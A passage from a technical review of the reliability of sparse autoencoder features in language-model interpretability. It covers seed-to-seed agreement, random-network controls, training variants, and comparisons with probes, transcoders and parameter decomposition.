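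Probes are quick to train, but an SAE analysis needs a new dictionary for each random network. Doing this for twenty copies of GPT-2 would take about 14 GPU-hours, and for twenty copies of Gemma-2-2B about 68. One or two copies are too few for a p-value below 0.05, but they are enough to show whether the original result is clearly larger than the results from random networks.

### Explanations as estimates

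*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mainly argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, and all four controls follow from that argument. A researcher fits a simpler model to limited data about the network, so the result needs a margin of error and a comparison with stated alternatives. Before fitting the model, the researcher should be able to say which questions the explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure their errors. The paper distinguishes four ways such an estimate can go wrong.

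| Problem | Example with an SAE | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A latent appears with only one seed, or wins among thousands by luck | More runs and separate test texts |
| Misspecification | Even the best dictionary reconstructs the activations poorly | Another kind of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Two different dictionaries fit equally well | Tighter limits on the allowed explanations, or more informative interventions |
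| Mismatch with the claim | A latent predicts a concept, and the researcher reports that the model computes it | A random-network comparison and a test of the claim itself |

Comparisons with random systems do little about non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. It gives an example with two components that each copy the input, 0 or 1, and an output that is 1 if either component is 1. Ablating one component doesn't change the output, so an explanation that names only the first component fits as well as one that names only the second. The two are equally simple, so preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help. But forcing the first component to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, and the explanation that names only the second component doesn't predict this. In a large network, researchers usually don't know in advance which intervention would distinguish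 the explanations, so the paper recommends reporting all the explanations that fit until they do.

It does not require these standards for exploratory work. Researchers can browse latents freely and apply the controls once they have a claim to test.

Hu and colleagues address the mismatch in the last row by separating the information a network represents from the information it uses. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Similarly, a latent that beats every random baseline at recognising citations shows that the model represents that information. To show that the model uses it, a researcher still needs an intervention that accounts for the cancellation effects described earlier. Hu and colleagues also treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, so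 a researcher should check whether a group of latents, or a direction that mixes several, explains the behaviour better before settling on a single latent.

### What a failed control shows

A failed control removes one piece of evidence for a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. If a frozen SAE contains an equally good citation detector, detection accuracy no longer supports the claim of a special citation feature. The original detector still works, and evidence from ablating it still counts if it outperforms the frozen SAE's latent on the same test. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. scored random samples of 100 or 200 latents per SAE, so their average results cannot show that any particular latent is spurious. Korznikov et al. describe their work as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

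According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other SAE researchers accepted the random-network result but defended SAEs by attributing part of it to the automatic explanation method. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) gives some support to this defence, because it notes that explanation scores depend on how well a language model writes and applies the explanation as well as on the latent. But the defence also means that a high explanation score is weak evidence for a feature.

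Heap and colleagues suggest that the SAE may instead be correctly describing the little that a random network does, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input. The latents would then be accurate, but would not reflect anything the model had learned. A latent that detects Supreme Court citations is just as useful if a random network provides one too, but claiming that the model has learned to recognise those citations requires a result that the random network can't match.

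When a rival explanation accounts for a latent's activations better than its original label does, the latent often needs only a new label. A latent that fires on the word "wait", which is common in worked solutions, is a smaller finding than a reasoning feature, but other researchers can check it in their own runs.

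## Training dictionaries that agree more between runs

Retraining an SAE with new seeds shows which latents recur, but getting more of them to recur requires changing how the SAE is trained. Longer training helps, as do the remedies for the dominant direction and starting from a pool of recurring latents. Other methods add constraints to ordinary training.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Ordinary training lets a latent's encoder direction e and decoder direction d diverge. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) measure this with an alignment score, the dot product e·d. In public SAEs for three language models, the latents formed two clusters, one well aligned and one with scores near zero. In a Pythia SAE, latents with higher scores also tended to have closer matches in a larger dictionary (correlation 0.65).

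Aligned training fixes every score at 1. It adjusts a free vector a for each latent and calculates the encoder direction from it:

e = a + ((1 − a·d) / ‖d‖²) d

If d = (1, 0) and a = (0.3, 0.5), then e = (1, 0.5). The first coordinate of e must be 1, but the second can take any value. An older method, weight tying, forces e to equal d and reconstructs less accurately.

In ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired. Aligned training left almost none dead and improved reconstruction at every width and sparsity tested. The main seed comparison used TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and k = 20. Aligned runs had more similar decoders than ordinary runs throughout training, but the paper shows the gap only in a plot, without stating the values. The reported drawbacks are small. On Gemma, ordinary SAEs with 110 or fewer active latents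 were slightly better for removing an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions. The paper also combined aligned training with p-annealing, which gradually turns the L1 penalty into something closer to a count of active latents. On Pythia-160M, p-annealing alone preserved the model's predictions slightly better than the combination, but only at the highest sparsity levels.

Some of the gain in agreement may come from having fewer dead latents, because the average includes every latent in the dictionary. If 20% of latents are dead and match only at the chance level of about 0.09, while the rest match at 0.70, the average is 0.58. If the dead latents matched as well as the rest, the average would rise to 0.70 without any change in the other latents.

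The constraint also can't resolve every ambiguity. In the earlier example of two pairs of directions in a plane, an exact encoder gives e·d = 1 for both pairs, so aligned training does not favor either pair.

### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook add the squared size of the weights to the TopK loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²)

Here ‖E‖² and ‖D‖² are the sums of the squared encoder and decoder weights. Because every decoder direction has length 1, ‖D‖² is constant and the penalty shrinks only the encoder. The table compares SAEs on Pythia-70M across three seeds. A latent counts as live if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder directions is above 0.1.

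| Measure | No penalty | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Live latents at k = 40 | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Average best decoder cosine, live latents | at most 0.32 | about 0.7 |
| Latents with a decoder match | under 10% | about 50% |
| Live latents matched on both encoder and decoder | under 2% | about 35% |

The improvement in the last row looks smaller as a count of shared latents than as a percentage. At k = 40 with the penalty, 35% of 1,699 latents are shared, or about 600, compared with fewer than 330 without it. The number of shared latents roughly doubled, while the dictionary shrank by about 90%.

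The baseline is also weak. Lim and colleagues used half as many latents on the same language model and found that 76% of the latents they labelled recurred in both other runs. The penalty may therefore help much less when the original SAEs are well trained.

Average explanation scores barely changed, although the penalised SAE had many more latents without a valid explanation. Penalised SAEs often gave some of the best trade-offs on four benchmark measures, including how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction. The paper shows these results only as normalised scores, so it is unclear exactly how much the penalty worsens reconstruction.

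Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary. That is plausible, since Peng and colleagues found much higher agreement between seeds in narrow dictionaries than in wide ones. Training an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 latents would test this, but Jedryszek and Crook leave that to future work. Until someone runs the test, researchers should try a smaller width before adding the penalty.

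### Constraining order, frequency or training text

Matryoshka SAEs must reconstruct activations from a few nested parts of the dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) extends this requirement to every starting segment, from the first latent alone to the whole dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 latents, the early latents agreed more between runs than in Matryoshka SAEs, but average agreement over the whole dictionary was lower and reconstruction was slightly worse. A related design, HierarchicalTopK, trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison, it raised the share of recurring latents from 52.2% to 71.6% and cut the share of latents found in only one run from 9.8% to 2.8%, while explained variance fell from 0.892 to 0.876.

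Another approach controls how often latents fire. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) divides the latents into groups, gives each group a target frequency and adjusts the encoder offsets to reach it. The paper proves that the method recovers every feature if the data follow its statistical model, and reports more consistent latents on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The guarantee applies to real activations only to the extent that they fit the statistical model, and a badly chosen target frequency could push every run towards the same wrong latents.

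*FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains TopK SAEs on text that the language model writes freely, starting from only the beginning-of-text marker. This is meant to avoid text from elsewhere, which may include material that the model handles poorly. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the method improved agreement between seeds. It is risky for auditing rare concepts, because the model may almost never write about them without a prompt.

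### Training on the model's output

A dictionary that explains the model's predictions might seem more likely to be unique than one that only reconstructs activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested this on GPT-2. They put the SAE's reconstruction into the model and trained the SAE to keep the next-token probabilities close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence:

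end-to-end loss = KL(new predictions, original predictions) + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A second version also penalised reconstruction errors at later layers. The table compares both with an ordinary SAE that had a similar effect on the model's loss. Each dictionary began with 46,080 latents.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Live latents | Do two seeds agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | Yes |
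| Match the output | 27.5 | 22,000 | No |
| Match the output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | Yes |

Matching the output alone gave the sparsest explanation but the least reproducible latents. Braun and colleagues conclude that many sets of latents can produce the same predictions through different paths in the network. For example, if later layers ignore a direction, adding any amount of it to a latent's decoder direction leaves the predictions unchanged, so the loss does not determine how much to include. Penalising errors at later layers rules out some of these alternatives. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training the ordinary SAE.

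These seed comparisons consist of plots of cosine similarity and don't include a share of matched features that could be compared with later work. All three objectives also used an L1 penalty, and later experiments on GPT-2 found much higher agreement with L1 than with TopK. The agreement in the first and third rows may therefore not carry over to TopK versions of the same objectives.

### Agreement without discovery

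It is easy to make runs agree if agreement is the only goal. If every run uses the same frozen random decoder, all the decoder directions match perfectly, although training discovered none of them. Such a dictionary can even look useful, since Korznikov and colleagues' frozen random decoders explained 57% of the variance on Gemma-2-2B.

Archetypal SAEs show how a similar problem can arise by accident. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, build each decoder direction from real data points:

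dᵢ = wᵢ₁c₁ + wᵢ₂c₂ + … + small correction

The c's are cluster centres of the activations, found by k-means, and the weights w are non-negative and sum to 1. On the vision model DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between paired latents was 0.927, compared with 0.542 for TopK. Explained variance was almost the same (0.893 and 0.895, respectively). Fel and colleagues attributed the higher similarity to the constraint.

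Latent i starts exactly at cluster centre i, so two runs that use the same centres have identical decoders before training begins. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) separated the effect of this shared start from that of the constraint. The table gives the average cosine between paired latents and the explained variance, after subtracting the mean activation.

| Training | DINOv2 cosine | DINOv2 variance | Pythia-160M cosine | Pythia-160M variance |
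|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK, random start | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary TopK, shared start | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

Ordinary SAEs with the shared start agreed more between runs than archetypal ones and reconstructed better, so the shared start is enough to explain the improvement. In a longer experiment on Pythia, archetypal SAEs with different random starts reached an average nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.65 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary ones reached 0.83. The archetypal constraint appears to have slowed convergence. These tests covered one class of images and one layer of one language model, with untuned settings, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

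The mean activation can also inflate agreement. When Brzozowski and Chung subtracted it on Pythia, the average cosine between two different cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002. Any method that keeps decoder directions near the uncentred data will therefore score high on agreement partly because the directions all point towards the mean.

Some methods add agreement between SAEs to the training loss. Jedryszek and Crook describe Mutual Feature Regularization, which trains several SAEs in parallel and encourages them to learn similar latents. Agreement within such a group is not independent evidence, because the training encourages it. A fair test would train two separate groups and compare a latent from one with the latents in the other.

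### Checking that the agreement reflects structure

The most direct check is to start the runs far apart and measure their similarity throughout training. If similarity rises from the chance level, the data and the loss are making the runs more alike. High similarity from the start is evidence only that training didn't separate them. The runs need to differ in everything that sets their starting point, including the data sample used to find cluster centres.

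When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different datasets from the same starting weights, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8 across the whole dictionary. They suspect the later latents had barely moved from their starting points. Reporting how far each latent moved would reveal such cases.

Rising similarity can still lead to a shared mistake, so the next check is recovery of known features. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic data, with 100 features in 80 dimensions, the two kinds of score often diverged:

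| SAE | Agreement between runs | Recovery of true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

On the synthetic data, ordinary SAEs agreed with one another more than they matched the true features. Matryoshka SAEs agreed with one another less than ordinary SAEs did, but recovered slightly more of the true features. Ordering improved both agreement and recovery, which is better evidence for it than improved agreement alone. However, the synthetic data favoured ordering because some features were much more common than others.

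Fel and colleagues offer similar evidence for archetypal SAEs. They made collages of known objects, ran them through vision models and checked how accurately the best latent detected each object. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE scored 0.95, TopK 0.81 and k-means alone 0.77. So the method may find useful structure even though its agreement between runs proves little. But they didn't test an ordinary SAE started from the cluster centres, so the starting point might explain this result too.

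For a real language model, SAEs trained with the same recipe should also agree much less between runs on a copy of the model with random weights, as ordinary TopK SAEs did on GPT-2. If agreement stays high there, it probably comes from the recipe. Researchers should compare the old and new SAEs at the same sparsity and number of live latents, and report both the number and percentage of latents shared. Finally, matched latents should fire on the same text and have similar ablation effects. Matching decoders alone can be misleading. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiments on images of handwritten digits, 48% of latents had a decoder match under one common weight initialization, but only 1.7% matched on both encoder and decoder.

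### When to retrain with a new method

When checking a published claim about a latent, running the old method with more seeds is a better use of compute than switching to a new method. A new method produces a different dictionary, so its reappearance rates don't measure how often the old method finds that latent. One run with the new method is still useful as a check on bias shared by the old method's runs.

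Running more seeds is also enough when the researcher can choose what to study. An ordinary GPT-2 TopK dictionary has more than 8,000 recurring latents, and labelling them takes less effort than testing a new method.

Retraining is worth more in these cases:

- **The old SAE has a known fault.** Examples are too little training, many dead latents or important latents that merely cancel one another. More seeds would measure the fault again.
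- **The finding needs many latents at once.** Raising the reappearance rate of ten independent latents from 90% to 97% increases the chance that a new run contains all ten from 35% to 74%.
- **Many people will reuse the dictionary.** A small improvement then benefits every later study, and nobody yet has old findings to recheck.

It is sensible to train two seeds with each method before switching. On Gemma-2-2B, the four SAEs would take about 5 GPU-hours with shared activations, under the earlier assumptions. Aligned training is a reasonable first candidate because it adds no setting to tune and improved reconstruction in most of its published tests. The weight penalty is a poor choice for an audit of rare concepts because the 90% of latents it removes could include the one the auditor needs.

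## When to use another method

When a finding fails to recur, another method may suit the claim better than an SAE. Shi and colleagues sort interpretability methods into four families: probes, sparse dictionaries, models that imitate a layer's computation, and decompositions of the weights. They grade the results on a single scale of strength, on which a successful probe supports a fairly weak claim and an explanation of the network's computation is a much stronger one.

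To choose a method, go down the table and stop at the first row that fits the claim.

| What the claim is about | Method to try first | What can change between runs |
|---|---|---|
| A concept named in advance | Linear probe or difference of means | The direction, if the labelled examples change |
| A concept that each run divides differently | The span of the related latents | The latents, and perhaps the span |
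| What one layer computes | The layer's neurons, then a transcoder | Many transcoder latents, but no neurons |
| How long a feature lasts across layers | Crosscoder | Measure this with at least two seeds |
| Which weights produce a behaviour | Parameter decomposition | Many of the parts, in tests on a small model |
| Ideas to test by other means | The SAE already at hand | Many latents, with little harm |

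### Concepts named in advance

An SAE learns its directions without labels. If the researcher already has a concept in mind and can label a few hundred examples, it is simpler to compute a direction from them. The difference of means, which served earlier as a control for interventions, takes one subtraction:

w = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

A linear probe fits w and an offset b, usually by logistic regression, so that the score w·x + b separates the two groups as well as possible.

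The difference of means and the best linear classifier can give very different directions. Suppose the means of the groups with and without the concept differ by 1 unit in each of two independent coordinates, and the variance within each group is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.01 in the second. The difference of means is (1, 1). The classifier divides each coordinate by its variance, which gives (1, 100), so it depends almost entirely on the second coordinate. This weighting makes the classifier the better detector, but the difference of means better describes how activations change when the concept is present, so it is the more natural choice for steering.

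Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared probes with SAEs in a 2025 report. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests in the activations of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They had expected a classifier that used only a few SAE latents to pick up fewer accidental cues and therefore to generalise better. The results went the other way:

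- A probe on the full activations was nearly perfect, including on the new data.
- A single SAE latent could not even fit the training data.
- About 20 latents together fitted the training data, but did distinctly worse on the new data.
- Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

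Other comparisons found similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested probes in difficult conditions, such as scarce data or noisy labels. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. For steering, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer in a chosen language. The difference of means scored 84.5 on the original activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions acted at different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

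Marks, an interpretability researcher, argues in a discussion of the DeepMind report that such probing tests provide little evidence about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not help, because a classifier restricted to a few concepts may not generalise better than one that uses everything. A co-author of the report replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, and that such a large gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. The probe is the better choice for someone who only needs a detector, whichever of them is right.

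The difference of means has no seed. Logistic regression with a penalty on large squared weights has a single best solution, so the starting point doesn't matter if training finishes. Only the examples can change the result. Let D² be the squared distance between the true group averages, V the average squared distance of an activation from its group's average, and n the number of examples per group. Two difference-of-means directions from separate samples then have a cosine of roughly:

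cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 2V / (nD²))

If D² is 5% of V, 50 examples per group give a cosine of about 0.56 and 500 give about 0.93. Researchers can check how stable the direction is by splitting their labelled examples in two, computing the direction from each half, and comparing the results. This check serves the same purpose as retraining an SAE and takes seconds.

Like a latent, a supervised direction may track something that always accompanies the concept instead of the concept itself, so the controls on changed inputs still apply. Marks describes a case where labels can't solve this, a set of biographies in which gender and profession go together. No labelled examples isolate gender, but a researcher can read the latents' explanations and remove the latents about gender. Deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on that task, and Marks accepts that this weakens the evidence for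 the SAE method. Anyone who uses latents in this way should repeat the removal in several runs.

### Claims about a subspace

If four repeat runs contain no match for the Supreme Court latent, but each has several latents that respond to Supreme Court citations, the runs may be dividing the same region differently. This seems to happen with many GPT-2 latents that appear in only one run. In that case, the claim should be about the subspace that the related latents span.

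The earlier example of two pairs of directions in a plane shows how this can work. No latent in one pair matches a latent in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. In a real dictionary, the test has five steps:

1. **Gather the latents.** In each run, take the latents that have no match in the other runs and fire more on Supreme Court citations than on other legal text. Use only half of the texts for this.
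2. **Take the leading directions.** Put the decoder directions, each of length 1, into the columns of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. The first r left singular vectors are the r perpendicular directions that capture most of the group. Call the matrix of these vectors U. Choose r from the first run, for example as the smallest number that captures 80% of the squared length, and keep it for the others.
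3. **Measure the overlap.** For runs A and B, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of U_AᵀU_B, divided by r. It is 1 if the spans are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular.
4. **Compare it with a baseline.** Two random spans have an average overlap of r/d, where d is the length of the activation vector.
5. **Intervene on the span.** Replace the part of the activation inside the span with its average, using the texts held back in the first step.

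If m is the average activation on comparable text, the intervention is:

h′ = h − UUᵀ(h − m)

With r = 10 and d = 768, the random overlap averages 0.013, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. Beating this baseline proves little, because two spans that contain the same dominant direction already have an overlap of at least 1/r, or 0.10. Researchers should therefore remove the dominant direction before the first step.

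Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, met a similar problem when they compared the subspaces that attention heads read and write. Their measure doesn't require a choice of r. Applied to two sets of decoder directions D_A and D_B, it uses M = DDᵀ for each set:

similarity = (sum of the products of matching entries of M_A and M_B) / (‖M_A‖ ‖M_B‖)

The calculated expected similarity for 128 random directions in 768 dimensions is 0.143, and 1,000 simulated pairs gave the same value. The same formula gives about 0.05 for 40 directions. No formula was available when the directions were weighted by how much the activations vary along them, so the expected similarity was estimated by simulating random matrices with the same weighting. The weighting has to match because activations that vary mostly along a few directions make even unrelated subspaces overlap.

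The most useful baseline is the overlap between spans for two different concepts. For example, the Supreme Court spans in runs A and B might overlap by 0.62. The baseline would then be the overlap between the Supreme Court span in run A and a bankruptcy law span chosen by the same rule in run B. A baseline of 0.55 would mean that the runs mostly share a region for legal text, while 0.15 would mean that the shared region is much more specific to the court.

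In the second case, if the interventions also agree, the researcher could write: "In both runs, ten dimensions carry information about Supreme Court citations. The two spans overlap by 0.62, compared with 0.15 for another legal topic, and removing either span lowers citation accuracy by a similar amount. The individual latents do not match." The researcher no longer claims that the model has a single feature for the court, but still makes a prediction that a third run could refute.

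A small r is essential. The region that one-run latents share in GPT-2 is too large to show whether the span for a single concept recurs, so researchers have to measure that in each project. On synthetic data, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the true single directions inside a shared region by clustering examples in which only one unstable latent was active. They leave a method for real models to future work.

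### What one layer computes

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, so it cannot show how a layer turned its input into its output. A transcoder is a sparse imitation of that step. It takes the input x of a feedforward layer and predicts the layer's output:

ŷ = Dσ(Ex + e) + d

A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from its input, rather than reconstruct the input. Each latent then links a pattern in the layer's input to a direction in its output, and researchers can connect latents at different layers in an attribution graph. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of later layers too. A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations at several layers together. It suits questions about how a feature persists across layers, but doesn't by itself explain how a layer computes that feature.

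Transcoders share the seed problem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained pairs of TopK transcoders, differing only in their starting weights, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder cosine similarities with some latent in the other run were both above 0.7. They used a similar rule to count latents that copy a single neuron of the original layer.

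| Latents | Shared between seeds | Share of dictionary | Shared latents that copy a neuron | Shared latents that do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 10,500 | 11,500 |

Most of the shared latents copy neurons, except at the largest width. Wider transcoders did find more stable latents that no single neuron provides, as the fivefold growth in the last column shows. Shabalin and Piotrowski still conclude that widening a transcoder does little to find new stable latents, because a million latents yield about as many shared ones as the layer has neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Their conclusion applies mainly to TopK transcoders. They report that JumpReLU transcoders have many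 shared latents that do not copy neurons, but they did not study them.

A model's own neurons are the natural baseline because using them requires no further training and no random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations and trained one linear map to correct the output. Substituting this approximation for the layer in Gemma 3 4B changed the model's predictions less than substituting a transcoder did, although the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. They also scored how well the transcoder reproduced the effect of small input changes on the layer's output. The full transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that copy neurons scored the same on their own, and the remaining latents scored about 0.05.

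For addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a claim about neurons would be just as informative as one about transcoder latents, and it would not depend on a seed. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found transcoder latents that copy these neurons, and ablating them cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoders do better than neurons on rare, specific patterns. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the strongest example for the best transcoder latent contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, while the strongest example for the best neuron almost never did. Neurons also respond to more unrelated things when they fire weakly. A claim about a transcoder latent that combines several neurons needs the same repeat runs as a claim about an SAE latent.

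Bushnaq and colleagues compared dictionaries trained with different seeds on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They averaged each latent's cosine similarity to its closest match in the other run. Transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer transcoders 0.61. Training both to match the model's final output instead of each layer's output lowered the scores to 0.44 and 0.35. This fits the earlier GPT-2 result, where SAEs trained only on the output were the least reproducible. None of these scores covers crosscoders, and the transcoder figures may not carry over, so a crosscoder project should train at least two seeds of its own before naming any latent.

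### Which weights produce a behaviour

A parameter decomposition splits the model's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + remainder

Piece c reads the direction v_c from the input and writes the direction u_c. For each input, the method estimates which pieces matter. Training keeps the number of these pieces small and requires the model's output to stay the same when any combination of the other pieces is partly or wholly removed.

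Parameter decomposition methods differ in how they test which pieces of a network can be removed without changing its output. An early version used attribution to estimate each piece's importance. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced this with random removals, because the earlier method took too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings. The 2026 successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for the removals that change the output most. Two pieces that merely cancel each other would fail this test, because removing only one of them changes the output.

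VPD can address questions that SAEs cannot, such as how computation is divided within an attention layer. In the 67-million-parameter model, Bushnaq and colleagues found pieces that each span several attention heads. One pair, for example, detects "it" with a verb such as "is". They also edited pieces by hand, which changed the model's emotion predictions in a predictable way.

VPD was compared with transcoders but not with ordinary SAEs. At the same sparsity, VPD preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders trained in the usual way. The best transcoders trained to match the final output beat VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but did much worse when those conditions changed. When all feedforward layers are replaced at once, each transcoder can receive either the original activations or ones that already contain errors from earlier replacements. Transcoders trained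 on the original activations raised the model's loss by as little as 0.18 when they received those activations, but by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received the ones with errors. VPD raised it by about 0.32 to 0.42 in both cases. So these transcoders had partly learned to work around one pattern of errors, and a circuit built from them could describe that workaround.

A named VPD piece is no safer to rely on than a named SAE latent, because VPD's agreement between seeds is also low. The average cosine between closest matches was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 before training. For whole pieces it was 0.28, against a baseline of 0.01. The whole-piece figure overstates the disagreement, because the cosine between two pieces is the product of their read and write cosines, so a pair with 0.7 on each side scores only 0.49.

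Bushnaq and colleagues report that only 2.7% of the pieces in a small VPD decomposition had more than one match in a decomposition eight times as large, compared with 57% of transcoder latents across a similar size range. They take this as a sign that VPD rarely splits features. But they counted only matches with a cosine above 0.5, and because agreement between decompositions is low, many VPD pieces probably have no match at that level. This would also keep the share with several matches low.

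For now, VPD is best suited to small models and to claims about the weights. It would be a poor replacement for an SAE whose only problem is that its latents change with the random seed.

### Ideas to test by other means

An unstable SAE can be good enough for generating hypotheses. Smith and colleagues used one to inspect the data for their harmful-request probes and found that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. A simple count can confirm this difference, so it doesn't matter whether an SAE trained with another seed would have had a latent for the brackets.

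This kind of use doesn't require an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* got similar results with simple baselines when looking for spurious correlations and poor-quality data. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the formatting problem without an SAE, given more time. Lamsiyah and colleagues still see a role for a reusable vocabulary of latents in exploring data without a fixed target, which a supervised probe cannot do. Searching an existing SAE takes little effort, but training one for this purpose is harder to justify until simpler methods have failed.

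If more than one run is available, it makes sense to search them all, including the latents that appear in only one run, because each run may suggest an idea the others missed. Later tests should correct for the number of ideas tried. If the final claim mentions the latent itself, the researcher has to check that latent across repeat runs.

### Does instability make SAEs the wrong tool?

Smith and colleagues concluded from their own results and other groups' failures at unlearning and steering that the field is probably over-invested in SAEs. Their team has made SAE research a lower priority, but keeps SAEs for exploring unexplained failures. They doubt that current SAEs find the model's true concepts. Synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues support this doubt, since most SAE designs missed over 90% of the known features. Smith and colleagues are also unsure whether such true concepts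 exist.

Others blame poor training, and some evidence supports them. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the encoder directions of latents that did not copy neurons had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting points, and many were above 0.8. Latents that have barely moved from different random starts cannot match, whatever the model contains. In a JumpReLU transcoder with the same starting scale, most of the latents in use had moved much further. But training alone is unlikely to remove the problem. In GPT-2 SAEs, the share of latents found in only one run had nearly stopped falling after 10 billion tokens.

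The evidence for using wider dictionaries is mixed. Wider dictionaries share a smaller percentage of their latents, but the transcoder table shows that the number they share can still rise. A good test would be to train very wide dictionaries, with enough active latents per token, until nearly all latents have moved away from their starting points, and then count the shared ones. If that number kept rising with width, much of today's instability would come from flaws in training. If it stopped rising at its current level, the case for width would be weaker.

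Some researchers think a description can be useful without being unique. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that networks may learn easily because they have many good solutions, and that a range of decompositions may be equally faithful to the model. They would rather have a faithful decomposition than a repeatable one. Marks is also content to treat SAEs as an elaborate form of clustering, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms, and two good clusterings of the same data can have different boundaries.

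Peng and colleagues give an example of a conclusion that holds even when many latents differ between seeds. At a width of 32,768, only 54.5% of their latents matched between two seeds, but the share that persisted in every larger dictionary was nearly the same for both seeds, at 48.5% and 48.8%.

The disagreement is partly about aims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, which works towards particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete account of the mechanism. Instability is a serious problem for the ambitious aim as long as it relies on individual latents. For the pragmatic aim, performance on the task matters more, and the evidence already favours probes for known concepts. A researcher who accepts that descriptions are not unique can no longer call a latent "the model's feature"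 for a concept just because it appeared in one dictionary.

### Results that should trigger a switch

| Result in the project | What to do next |
|---|---|
| A difference-of-means direction detects and steers as well as the latent | Use the supervised direction |
| The latent has no match in four repeats of full length | Compare spans |
| Spans for the concept overlap no more than spans for related concepts | Claim only what the original direction does, if it works on new prompts |
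| The explanation depends on how a layer produced the latent's activation | Look for neurons, then train two transcoders |
| A transcoder circuit changes when the replacements receive each other's errors | Repeat the interventions in the original model, or try parameter decomposition if the model is small |

When a latent reappears in one to three of four repeat runs, training more seeds is better than switching methods, because four runs leave its true reappearance rate very uncertain. Low average agreement across the dictionary isn't a reason to switch either, if the latent in question recurs.

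Two smaller changes are also worth trying first. One is to use a different layer. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs on later layers of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 generally had fewer one-run latents, though some Pythia models did not follow this pattern. The other is to use a much smaller dictionary, if broad categories are enough. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained five SAEs with only 15 latents each on the reasoning model ORZ-7B, and on average 14 of the 15 matched between seeds at the usual 0.7 threshold. A dictionary of that size can separate broad types of reasoning, but it is too small to include latents for topics as specific as Supreme Court citations.

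## Reporting the result

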